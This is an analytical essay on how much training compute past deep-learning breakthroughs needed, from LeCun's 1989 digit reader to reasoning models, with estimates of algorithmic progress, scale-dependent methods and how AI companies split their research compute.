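In the 1990s, most AI researchers regarded neural networks as a dead end, so the history of deep learning shows how much compute an unpopular method needed to convince people, and how much more developers used once it had. Five cases cover most of that history: a digit reader from 1989, AlexNet, the transformer, GPT-3, and models that reason before answering. In some of these cases the hardware was ready before anyone had the idea, while in others the idea came first but wasn't practical until the hardware improved.

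### A digit reader in 1989

Nearly all neural networks still learn by backpropagation, which calculates how much each parameter in a network contributed to the error. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) dates its invention to 1963, with reinventions in 1976 and 1988. The convolutional network, which detects the same small patterns everywhere in an image, dates from 1982. In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs combined the two to read handwritten digits from postal codes.

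Their network had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels. It went through the images 23 times, which took three days on a Sun workstation. Processing one image took about 64,000 multiplications and as many additions, or 128,000 FLOP, and the corrections tripled that. So:

3 × 128,000 × 7,291 × 23 ≈ 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP

Epoch AI estimates 1.5 × 10¹² FLOP for the same network, over 20 times as much. Such gaps are not unusual for old models, and Epoch AI warns that its least certain estimates could be off by a factor of 30 in either direction. The training run was probably among the larger ones of its time, since another AT&T digit reader from that year took about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP.

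For reading digits, the idea was the last thing needed, because an ordinary workstation was enough once somebody combined backpropagation with convolution. AlexNet recognised objects in photographs in 2012 with the same basic kind of network, but it took between 300,000 and 8 million times as much compute, depending on which estimate of the compute used in 1989 is right. LeCun's workstation would have needed between 3,000 and 60,000 years to train AlexNet.

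### What better methods could have done in 1989

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the 1989 network and trained it on a laptop in 90 seconds. The original images seem to be lost, so he used shrunken images of digits from a later collection. He then added newer methods while keeping the network the same size.

| Version | Errors on 2,007 test images | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original result, 1989 | 102 | 5.00% |
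| Karpathy's re-run | 82 | 4.09% |
| With a modern loss function | 87 | 4.38% |
| Also with a modern optimiser | 72 | 3.59% |
| Also with slightly shifted copies of the images | 43 | 2.19% |
| Also with dropout and a new non-linearity | 32 | 1.59% |
| Old methods, seven times as many images | 54 | 2.74% |
| Modern methods, seven times as many images | 24 | 1.25% |

Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training so that the network can't depend too heavily on any one part. The optimiser is the rule for how far to move each parameter.

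Better methods alone removed about 60% of the errors. The first two changes had effects small enough to be chance, which could easily move these counts by about nine, but the later gains are too large to be luck. Karpathy judged every change on the same test images, which probably makes the last figures look slightly too good. Even the slowest of these versions would have taken less than twelve days on the 1989 workstation, so LeCun's group had enough compute to build a much better digit reader and lacked only the methods.

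Those ideas took little compute to use, but finding them might have taken a lot. Karpathy needed about six minutes to test dropout, and he already knew that it worked. In 1989 the same test would have taken nearly two weeks, and a researcher would also have had to test many bad ideas.

More data would also have helped, but training would have taken much longer. Using 50,000 images with the old methods cut the errors by a third, but Karpathy also made 100 passes through them. That is 30 times as much training as in 1989, or about three months on the workstation.

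Some modern inventions didn't help. Karpathy built a miniature transformer for images, with roughly as many parameters and operations as the 1989 network, and couldn't get it to match the older design. Other techniques that today's networks rely on matter only in much larger models. These techniques have scale thresholds, and anyone who had tried a transformer on digits in 1989 would have been working below one. Karpathy concluded that without a bigger computer he would soon have run out of improvements.

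### AlexNet and Hinton's list

Geoffrey Hinton, whose students built AlexNet with him, once listed four things that had held neural networks back. *Moore's Law and AGI Timelines* (2017) quotes the list and asks what each item implies about hardware:

- Labelled datasets were thousands of times too small.
- Computers were millions of times too slow.
- Researchers gave the parameters bad starting values.
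- They used the wrong non-linearity, the function that each artificial neuron applies to the sum of its inputs.

The slow computers are clear evidence that progress depended on hardware. According to the post, the starting values are mild evidence that ideas were important, and the non-linearity is weak evidence for hardware, because theory had steered researchers away from the function that turned out to work best, ReLU. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone, which gives it a sharp corner, and theorists preferred smooth functions. Researchers discovered its advantages by trial and error, which gets easier as computers get faster.

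When Karpathy put ReLU into the 1989 network and changed nothing else, he got no substantial improvement. So Hinton's four problems were not independent. A researcher who had fixed the non-linearity while computers were still too slow would have seen little benefit and had no reason to think it mattered.

AlexNet trained for less than a week on two gaming GPUs, which had launched at about $500 each, and used 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Neither deep networks nor GPUs were new. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) traces the use of GPUs for machine learning back to 2005. By 2010 deep networks were setting records at reading digits, and one beat every rival at recognising traffic signs before AlexNet appeared. AlexNet also had ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. In this case, hardware and data were the last requirements to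 be met, but the seven years between the first GPU experiments and AlexNet show that suitable chips were not enough on their own.

AlexNet set a record for training compute among the AI projects in Sevilla and colleagues' data, but AI projects were small then. The fastest supercomputer of 2012 could have performed as many operations as AlexNet's training used in about half a minute.

### The transformer and GPT-3

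The transformer is the best example of a breakthrough that needed little compute. The largest version in the 2017 paper trained for three and a half days on eight GPUs and used about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. One H100 running at 40% of its peak could now repeat that run in about 16 hours. Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, said in a November 2025 interview with Patel that no single experiment in the paper used more than 64 GPUs, which he compared to about two of today's GPUs.

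In the same year, DeepMind trained two versions of its Go program, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI's *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models* reports that these were the first models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, over ten times as much as any earlier model. Training AlphaGo Zero took roughly 10,000 times as much compute as training the transformer. Computers had been powerful enough to train the transformer for some time before it was invented.

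GPT-3 is the opposite case, because it was mainly a much larger version of GPT-2. Researchers had trained neural networks to predict the next word since at least 2003, and OpenAI had applied the method to transformers with GPT in 2018 and GPT-2 in 2019. Training GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a record at the time and about 1.5 times as much as AlphaGo Zero.

OpenAI spent close to the most it was willing to spend on training GPT-3. After training, its researchers found that a bug had left some test questions in the training data, but they decided that retraining the model would cost too much. Sevilla and colleagues cite an estimate of $4.6 million for GPT-3, against $35 million for AlphaGo Zero three years earlier. So although GPT-3's training used a record number of FLOP, it cost far less than the most expensive AI projects.

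Pretraining looks like another breakthrough that started small if GPT, a much smaller model than GPT-3, counts as its real demonstration. But GPT and GPT-2 did not start a race to build larger models. In Sutskever's account, scaling laws and GPT-3 suddenly made everyone realise they should scale up. OpenAI needed a large model to prove that size itself would bring new abilities, such as learning a task from a few examples in the prompt.

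### Reasoning models

OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024 but has not published its training compute. Sutskever says only that o1 was arguably "not the most compute-heavy thing in the world".

The compute is easier to estimate for DeepSeek's R1, which followed in January 2025. Its reinforcement learning cost an estimated $1 million, enough for 500,000 chip-hours at $2 an hour. If the chips were as fast as H100s and ran at 40% of their peak, they would perform 7 × 10²³ FLOP. The true figure is probably lower, because chips run less efficiently when a model is writing text. R1 started from a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That pretraining took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times as much as GPT-3.

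So the new stage added at most about a fifth to the training compute. The basic method of rewarding correct answers already existed, but it depends on a strong base model, which was the last ingredient to become available.

Developers then scaled up reinforcement learning very quickly. By November 2025, Sutskever was repeating claims from social media that developers were spending more compute on it than on pretraining. This is hearsay, but his explanation is plausible. A single attempt can take hundreds of thousands of steps, and the model learns only from the final grade, so it learns little relative to the compute used.

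Sutskever expects value functions to reduce this waste. A value function estimates how well an attempt is going before it ends, as a chess player can tell that losing a piece was bad without finishing the game. If an approach turned out to be hopeless after a thousand steps, the model could learn from that immediately. He thinks developers could get the same results without value functions, only more slowly. If he is right, the next advance in this area will lower the compute needed for a given ability.

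Reasoning also made each answer more expensive. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, the costs are roughly as follows:

| Task | Tokens written | Inference compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| A short answer | 500 | 4 × 10¹⁴ |
| An answer with a hundred times as much text | 50,000 | 4 × 10¹⁶ |
| OpenAI's work on a Millennium problem (2026) | 100 billion | 8 × 10²² |

A billion short answers would take about a hundredth of the compute that Meta used to train Llama, while a billion long ones would take slightly more than the whole training run. At Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ operations a second, a brain would need 25 years to perform as many operations as the Millennium problem took.

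Easy questions don't need this much compute, and the same model can give a short answer when that is good enough. But a forecast that counted only training compute would have missed most of the compute this breakthrough needed.

### How the demonstrations compare with the largest runs

| Breakthrough | Date of the idea | First convincing demonstration | Largest run that year (FLOP) | Later runs (FLOP) | What came last |
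|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation for images | 1963 to 1982 | 1989: one workstation, 6 × 10¹⁰ to 1.5 × 10¹² FLOP | Probably similar | 5 × 10¹⁷ (AlexNet) | The idea for digits, hardware for photographs |
| Deep networks on GPUs | 1989 for the network, 2005 for GPUs | AlexNet, 2012: two GPUs, 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | AlexNet itself | 2 × 10²³ (AlphaGo Zero) | Hardware and data |
| Transformer | 2017 | 2017: eight GPUs, 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 2 × 10²³ | 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | The idea |
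| Large-scale pretraining | 2018 | GPT-3, 2020: a GPU cluster, 3 × 10²³ FLOP | GPT-3 itself | 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | Compute |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | Before 2023 | o1, 2024: unpublished. R1, 2025: up to 7 × 10²³ FLOP after 3 × 10²⁴ of pretraining | At least 4 × 10²⁵ in 2024 | Reportedly more than pretraining | A strong base model |

People often infer from this history that breakthroughs start small and that developers add much more compute later. The second half of this claim holds up well. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates that training compute grew 300,000-fold between those two systems. Grok 4 took about 20 million times as much compute as the first transformer. But Grok 4 is a transformer, a pretrained model and a reasoning model, so the five rows overlap and are not independent evidence.

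The first half is much weaker. The transformer was first demonstrated with thousands of times less compute than the largest training run of that year. R1 took about a tenth as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B, even counting its pretraining. But AlexNet and GPT-3 both set records for training compute, and the 1989 network was probably close to the record for its time.

The claim is more plausible if you measure demonstrations by their cost in dollars. AlexNet ran on about $1,000 worth of graphics cards, and GPT-3 cost a few million dollars. OpenAI may have spent far more on the model that o1 was built on, but DeepSeek soon got similar results for several million dollars. A large AI company, or even a well-funded start-up, could afford any of these sums today.

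Sutskever makes a similar case. He says research needs some compute, but that it is "far from obvious" that it needs the largest amount ever used. His examples are AlexNet, the transformer, the image network ResNet, and o1. He leaves out GPT-3, which he also worked on and which supports his case least. He places GPT-3 in an "age of scaling" from 2020 to 2025. He thinks that age is now giving way to another age of research, this time with big computers.

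Patel objected that the transformer didn't become famous immediately, and that people built on it because it kept working with more and more compute. Sutskever agreed. Patel then asked how Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, could tell, without a leading laboratory's compute, which of 50 ideas was the next transformer. Sutskever answered that the company had raised $3 billion, and that its larger rivals have to divide their compute among customers, products and many separate projects.

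He has an interest in believing that this is enough, but the transformer is evidence that a first demonstration can need little compute. A student with one rented chip could produce the first evidence for the next idea if it is like the transformer, but if it is more like GPT-3, only a few companies could, and they would have to be willing to risk a record training run on it.

Sutskever also mentioned that human neurons may do more computing than most people think, which may be part of why people learn so well. If so, a system that learns as well as a person might need more compute than he hopes. He still expected such a system within 5 to 20 years.

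### Sutton's reading and Hooker's

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is the best-known attempt to draw a moral from this history. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that general methods that can use more computation eventually win by a large margin. Researchers tend to plan as if their computing power were fixed, so they build in their own knowledge of the problem. This helps at first but then stops helping, and as computing gets cheaper, a simpler method overtakes theirs.

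In chess, one of Sutton's examples, many researchers had tried to write human understanding of the game into their programs, and were dismayed when a program that relied on massive search beat Kasparov. Twenty years later, search combined with learning from self-play beat approaches based on human knowledge in Go. In a speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods that did far more calculation beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learned from examples replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes.

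Sutton's account fits the column of later runs very well. It is also a reason for caution for people such as Marcus and Rossi, who expect progress from building more structure into AI. But Sutton is describing which methods win as compute grows, and he doesn't address how much compute a new method needs at the start. A successor to deep learning could make very good use of extra compute and still work on one GPU.

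The lesson also leaves open how much built-in structure is too much. Sutton acknowledges that modern vision networks keep convolution, which builds in the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in an image. In Karpathy's tests, a network with this assumption beat a miniature transformer with fewer built-in assumptions. Built-in knowledge helps more when compute is scarce. Since Sutton's argument depends on computing getting exponentially cheaper, a long slowdown in hardware progress would weaken it.

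Sara Hooker draws a different lesson in an essay she wrote at Google. She says an idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the machines and software of its time, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks lost that lottery for decades because they need huge numbers of multiplications, which can be done in parallel, but ordinary processors worked through instructions one by one and spent much of their time waiting for memory.

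Researchers had argued since the early 1980s that neural networks needed massively parallel machines. Some companies built unusual computers in that decade, but mostly for logic-based programs. The standard programming languages of AI also suited logic, and LeCun's group had to write its own software to simulate neural networks. The chips that finally worked were GPUs, which came from the video-game industry. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats, and a year later another group did the same task with four GPUs and two ordinary cores.

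LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, told an audience of chip designers that the history of neural nets is "inextricable from hardware". In one of the earliest networks, the parameters were dials that motors turned.

Hooker worries that the lottery is becoming harder to win because chipmakers now design chips for today's networks. She mentions capsule networks, an alternative design meant to better handle rotated objects and how an object's parts fit together. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about text diffusion, which drafts a whole passage and then refines it. Nobody knows whether either method would have won on suitable chips, and Hooker admits that nobody can rerun history with different hardware.

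Hooker's account explains the long wait before AlexNet better than Sutton's does, and it makes it harder to say whether a successor to deep learning will need more compute. The same method could seem to need a lot of compute on GPUs but little on a chip designed for it, which was also the point of Cannell's disagreement with Byrnes. Hooker estimates that developing a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years. A leading AI company could now easily pay several times that amount, so the development time would matter more, at least to anyone who expects AGI before 2030.

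### The methods missing from the list

The table includes only methods that worked, so it leaves out ideas that failed because nobody had enough compute. Epoch AI adds a model to its database only if somebody trained it, and marks it as notable if, for example, it has many citations, a high training cost, many users or a record result.

Some of the choices behind such data have the opposite effect. Sevilla and colleagues left five models out of their trends because they used unusually little compute for their time, and noted that such models often came from relatively new areas, such as poker. One might expect breakthroughs in new areas to need little compute. The data also cover only the final training run, so they don't show how much compute went into earlier failed attempts.

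The missing failures are the more serious problem. If there were 30 equally good ideas, the first needing 10¹¹ FLOP to work, the next 10¹², and so on up to 10⁴⁰, researchers with runs the size of Grok 4's could so far have shown that at most 16 of them work. A table of the successes would look the same whether or not the other 14 existed. So the fact that no past breakthrough needed an impossible amount of compute is no evidence about whether the next one will. The selection argument about undiscovered methods starts from the same fact.

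These cases are also a poor guide to what a successor to deep learning would need. The transformer, GPT-3 and o1 were all advances within deep learning, so their inventors could use its existing chips, software and data. A successor might not be able to use any of these. The closest precedent is the rise of deep learning itself, which took 23 years from LeCun's digit reader to AlexNet, mostly because hardware and data were inadequate. That is only one precedent, though, and the computing power available for AI research is growing much faster now than in the 1990s.

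Most of the failures we know about are ideas that later succeeded. Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer in 1837 but never built it, partly because he couldn't get parts made precisely enough. Others rediscovered its main principles a century later. Sutskever says that researchers in the 1990s had good ideas about neural networks, but that their computers could run only very small demonstrations, which convinced nobody. A table of AI breakthroughs drawn up in 2000 might have listed neural networks only as a good way to read digits.

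## Measurements of how better methods depend on scale

AI methods and computers improved over the same years, so a list of breakthroughs can't show how much each contributed to progress. Researchers separate the two by measuring how much less training compute newer models need to reach a fixed result, such as a certain error rate. If an old method needs three times as much compute as a new one for the same result, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of three.

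### How fast methods improve

An early study, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), found that by 2019, seven years after AlexNet, a network could match AlexNet's accuracy on photographs with 44 times less compute. The compute needed had halved every 16 months, a fall of about 1.7-fold a year. Newer networks needed fewer passes through the images and fewer operations per image. The 44-fold gain depends partly on how wasteful AlexNet's training was. If its designers had stopped after 62 passes, the gain would have been 30-fold. This study led Cotra to expect slow algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses a higher 2022 estimate for computer vision of 0.4 orders of magnitude (2.5-fold) a year.

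In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that better methods halved the compute language models needed for a given performance about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. This is the source of the usual figure of about threefold a year. They collected over 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard sets of text, and fitted a scaling law that also accounted for better methods. They found that growth in compute had contributed more to the models' improvement than better methods had.

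Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before models get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by combining 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single ability score for each model. They then assumed that:

ability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* rises as methods improve. Llama models that Meta trained in several sizes with the same recipe gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Better methods therefore reduced the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of *e*^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. But the estimate of *k* comes from only three families of four models each. Using Llama 2 alone would give a yearly factor of 4, using Llama 3.1 alone would give 20, and the full uncertainty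 range is 1 to 50.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the highest estimate, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level of ability, the author tracked which models from 2023 to 2025 reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell 16-fold per year at the median level and 60-fold per year in a weighted average. The author forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

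| Study | Fixed result | Models | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7× |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Performance on two sets of text | Language models, 2012–2023 | About 3× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Combined score on 38 benchmarks | Leading language models to 2025 | 6× |
| MIRI | Score on a benchmark index | Most economical models, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× |

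These studies disagree partly because they measure different things. MIRI measured how quickly developers can match an ability that some model already has. This is easier than reaching the ability first, because developers can train a small model on a larger one's output, a technique called distillation. The usual count of compute leaves out what went into the larger model. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. A commenter on MIRI's post accepted that the cost of reaching a benchmark score had fallen 16- to 26-fold, but thought this overstated progress in methods.

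In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who led both studies that bear his name, explains further problems. Few models have known training compute, so a single pair can produce an absurd result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. At that rate, a year's improvement would be a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million. Parker Whitfill found a subtler problem in the 2024 study, which assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. If the laboratories with the most compute also have the best methods, it is hard to separate the effects of compute and methods statistically. Correcting for this could reduce the estimated rate of progress by up to a factor of nine.

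Agreement between estimates can also be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three estimates, all of three- or fourfold a year, agree by coincidence. Two concern the compute used for training, and the third concerns the cost of running a finished model, which has fallen mostly because of distillation.

Ho now guesses that progress is about tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold, and he says his answer could easily change. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on a broad test of knowledge. This simple comparison suggests a gain of two- to fivefold a year.

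### Taking a modern model apart

At the rate in the 2024 study, methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They built a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

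| Newer component | Gain over the older one |
|---|---|
| A newer non-linearity (SwiGLU) | 1.17× |
| A newer way to encode the order of words | 1.44× |
| A newer schedule for the size of training steps | Under 1.05× |
| Rescaling the numbers before each main operation instead of after it | 1.87× |
| A newer optimiser (AdamW) | 1.67× |

The papers that introduced such components usually claimed larger gains than later comparisons found. Replacing components one at a time also exaggerates how much each one contributed, because the gains overlap. Multiplying the separate gains from four changes made since 2017 gives 3.55, but when Gundlach and colleagues reversed all four together, the model needed only 1.33 times as much compute. They compare replacing a single component to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would perform worse than in a Model T.

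Even replacing the whole transformer with an LSTM, the kind of language network that came before it, increased the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9. Other studies suggest that better data and other changes the experiments didn't test reduce the compute needed by less than another factor of ten. So the known inventions seem to explain less than a 100-fold saving in compute, when they should explain a 22,000-fold saving. Most of the difference disappears if some methods save more compute in large models than in small ones.

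### Why small trials can mislead

Suppose that a model's error depends on its training compute *C* as follows. (These numbers are invented and don't describe any real method.)

old method: error = *C*^−0.05

new method: error = 1.5 × *C*^−0.06

The new method starts out worse because of the factor of 1.5, but its error falls faster as compute grows. The two errors are equal when *C*^0.01 = 1.5, so *C* = 1.5¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. To match the new method trained with *C* FLOP, the old method would need *C*^0.2 / 1.5²⁰ times as much compute.

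| Training compute (FLOP) | Old error | New error | What the new method is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 0.158 | 0.164 | 0.48× compute |
| 10¹⁸ | 0.126 | 0.125 | 1.2× |
| 10²⁰ | 0.100 | 0.095 | 3× |
| 10²⁴ | 0.063 | 0.054 | 19× |

A researcher who has only 10¹⁶ FLOP per trial will find that the new method is 4% worse, equivalent to losing half the compute, and will probably drop it. A laboratory that uses it for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP gets a result that would take the old method 19 times as much compute. The new method has a scale threshold, but it needs less compute than the old one for any result that takes the old method more than 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

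A researcher could still discover this by running small trials at several scales. At 10¹⁴, 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ FLOP, the new method's error is 8.7%, 6.2% and 3.8% higher than the old method's, so the gap shrinks as compute grows. But the pattern would be visible only if repeated runs of the same method agreed to well within 2%. Predicting the gain at large scale is even harder. If the researcher measured the errors at 10¹⁶ FLOP correctly but underestimated the difference between the two exponents by 10%, the predicted gain at 10²⁴ FLOP would be 13 instead of 19.

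### LSTMs against transformers

An LSTM reads text one token at a time and has to keep everything it will need later in a memory of fixed size. A transformer can look back directly at any earlier token in its input, using a mechanism called attention. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of network on the same web text at a range of sizes. The transformers had up to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs about 20 million. From every loss they subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the error that no model can avoid because text is never completely predictable. They then fitted these curves to the rest:

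transformer: 86.2 × *C*^−0.093

LSTM: 39.7 × *C*^−0.067

As in the invented example, the newer method has a larger number in front and a steeper slope. The curves cross near 10¹³ FLOP, a tiny amount even in 2017, so researchers then could easily see that transformers were better. Above that point, each tenfold increase in compute makes a transformer's advantage about 2.4 times larger. By these formulas, an LSTM needs about 6 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP, 90 times as much at 10¹⁸, and over 3,000 times as much at 10²².

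Most other inventions don't seem to change the slope. A transformer built like the 2017 original had an exponent of 0.089, close to the 0.093 of a modern one, and changing the optimiser also made little difference. Earlier studies cited by Gundlach and colleagues found almost no difference in slope between several other designs. But one of them, from 2021, found that transformers have a steeper slope than LSTMs in speech recognition, so the main result doesn't depend on a single experiment with text.

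The paper identifies one other improvement whose benefit depends strongly on scale, a change in how developers divide compute between parameters and training text. Under a scaling law from 2020, most additional compute should go to more parameters. With ten times the compute, a developer would use about five times as many parameters but only twice as much text. Under a 2022 correction, known as Chinchilla after the model that demonstrated it, both should increase in about equal proportion. Assuming the 2022 law is right, Gundlach and colleagues calculated that the two recipes are nearly equal at 10²⁰ FLOP, but that the newer one saves a factor of seven in compute at 10²³ FLOP.

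The current version of the paper estimates a total gain of 3,360-fold since LSTMs, at the compute it takes as typical of notable models in 2023. Switching from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction 3.7, and everything else about 2.6. An earlier version gave a total of 6,930. Both totals are much closer to 22,000 than the small-scale experiments suggested. In both versions, the switch to transformers and the Chinchilla correction, which depend on scale, account for nearly 90% of the gain, measured in orders of magnitude.

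### How far to trust the extrapolation

The team trained its LSTMs with at most about 10¹⁷ FLOP each, so the figure for 2023 extrapolates their curves by several orders of magnitude. To test how much this matters, the team made the difference between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller, while holding the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every case, so that finding is much more reliable than the estimate of the total.

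The LSTM's slope could also be wrong. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers well, but hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues say that better training settings might narrow the gap. They mention that an older optimiser long seemed far worse than newer ones for training transformers, until other researchers found settings that removed most of the difference.

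In an article for Epoch AI, Ho also objects that if better methods help mainly when compute grows, progress should have slowed when training runs stopped growing much, but models kept improving over the following year. He thinks better data explains this more easily. He also doubts that changes in network design alone could have raised efficiency tenfold a year, because DeepSeek-V3 would then be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out six years earlier and doesn't look very different in design.

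*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) makes the fullest case that most of the progress credited to algorithms came from better data. Developers once trained on raw web pages, but they now filter the pages heavily and add text that other models have written to teach particular skills. Better data also helped produce the strong base models that reinforcement learning needed. But Millidge thinks algorithms have begun to contribute more again, and cites new designs from DeepSeek and Google and a new optimiser, Muon.

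In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one public training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on the combinations, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Over the six years, newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12 and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. The 2025 recipe and data together reduced it by a factor of only about 15, compared with the 44 that multiplying the separate factors gives. A factor of 15 over six years is 1.57-fold a year, and this annual rate is about half the usual estimate for language models.

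Patel and Han point out that small models may understate the benefit of better recipes. Many changes to network design since 2019 keep very large training runs from breaking down or running out of memory, and small runs rarely have either problem. Their experiment also measured performance only on simple tests, mostly multiple choice, which may favour particular kinds of text. The experiment confirms that progress at a small, fixed scale has been slow, but it can't rule out the much larger gains that Gundlach and colleagues expect at greater scale.

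### Gains that grow and gains that fade

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues drew the same distinction earlier in 2025, in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. They sorted well-known improvements into those that depend on compute and those that don't, and tested some of each on a small model. The compute-dependent ones made no difference or made the model slightly worse, while the others helped. The researchers judged the compute-dependent group to be more important. Improvements in that group often involved attention, while those that helped at every scale mostly didn't.

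The share of progress that depends on scale may be even larger than Gundlach and colleagues estimate. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, looks at mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Gundlach and colleagues treated the gain from this design as a constant of about 2x. One other study put it at 7x with 10²² FLOP, and another at 20x with 10²⁰ FLOP. Although their estimates differ, both studies found that the gain keeps growing with compute.

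Other gains shrink with scale. According to Forethought, one paper claims that filtering training text helps small models but eventually hurts large ones, so that with enough compute, not filtering at all would be best. Patel and Han suspect that a large model can learn from mediocre text that would waste a small model's limited capacity. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many new ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." So researchers who rely on small trials will adopt some methods that help less at large scale, and reject some that would have worked.

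Growth in training compute can also raise the measured rate of progress without any new inventions. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if developers just trained the same transformer with more compute every year, its efficiency would still grow by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, though not at all relative to an ordinary transformer. Some of the threefold annual gain in the usual estimates could therefore come from old ideas that help more as training runs grow. If so, the annual gain would shrink when training runs stop growing.

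Forethought estimates how much this matters using the earlier version of the paper, which gives a total efficiency gain of 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain would have been only 155-fold, and efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. Nearly all of that smaller gain came from replacing LSTMs with transformers, the only idea in those eight years that made a big difference at that scale. This is evidence against the hope that small improvements to deep learning will soon let a hobbyist train what only the largest companies can train today.

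Forethought draws a more optimistic conclusion for large developers. Scale-dependent methods become easier to notice as these developers use more compute, because even a poor version will beat a carefully tuned older method. If nobody had invented the transformer in 2017, its advantage at today's scale would be so large that even a clumsy attempt would reveal it.

### Comparing across paradigms

All of these measurements compare neural networks that learn by backpropagation, and most compare language models that predict the next token. They cover improvements within deep learning, not a change of paradigm. Researchers can directly compare the losses of even an LSTM and a transformer, because both can learn from the same text on the same chips. A system that doesn't predict tokens has no comparable loss, so they would have to compare how well it performs tasks.

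There may also be no level of performance that both methods can reach, and so no point at which to compare them. If LLMs level off below some ability, as some of their critics expect, no amount of compute would get them there. Gundlach and colleagues note that the compute-equivalent gain may then be undefined, because the old method would need infinite compute to catch up.

The LSTM comparison supports Byrnes's premise about differences between learning algorithms, and also shows that such differences can grow with scale. But it can't test his estimate for a brain-like algorithm, because nobody can measure how that algorithm scales until there is a working version to train.

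## How much compute the search for new methods takes

AI companies already use several times as much compute for experiments and other research as for training the models they release. It's much less clear how much of that research compute goes toward looking for new methods, or whether finding one would require it.

### How companies divide their compute

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent nearly $7 billion on compute in 2024: $1.8 billion on serving users and $5 billion on research and development (R&D). The final training runs of the models it released over about a year, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, cost about $500 million. The other $4.5 billion paid for trial runs, artificial training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. The spending figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last quarter.

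MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies, disclosed their spending on R&D compute when they went public in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares that spending with estimates of what the companies' released models cost to train.

| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
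| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

A company that copies the leaders should be able to skip many of their experiments, which fits with MiniMax spending a higher share on final runs. But that share depends heavily on one video model, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the company's main family of video models, the share falls to about 12%. The percentages are also shares of money rather than FLOP. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, so final runs account for a larger share of the computation.

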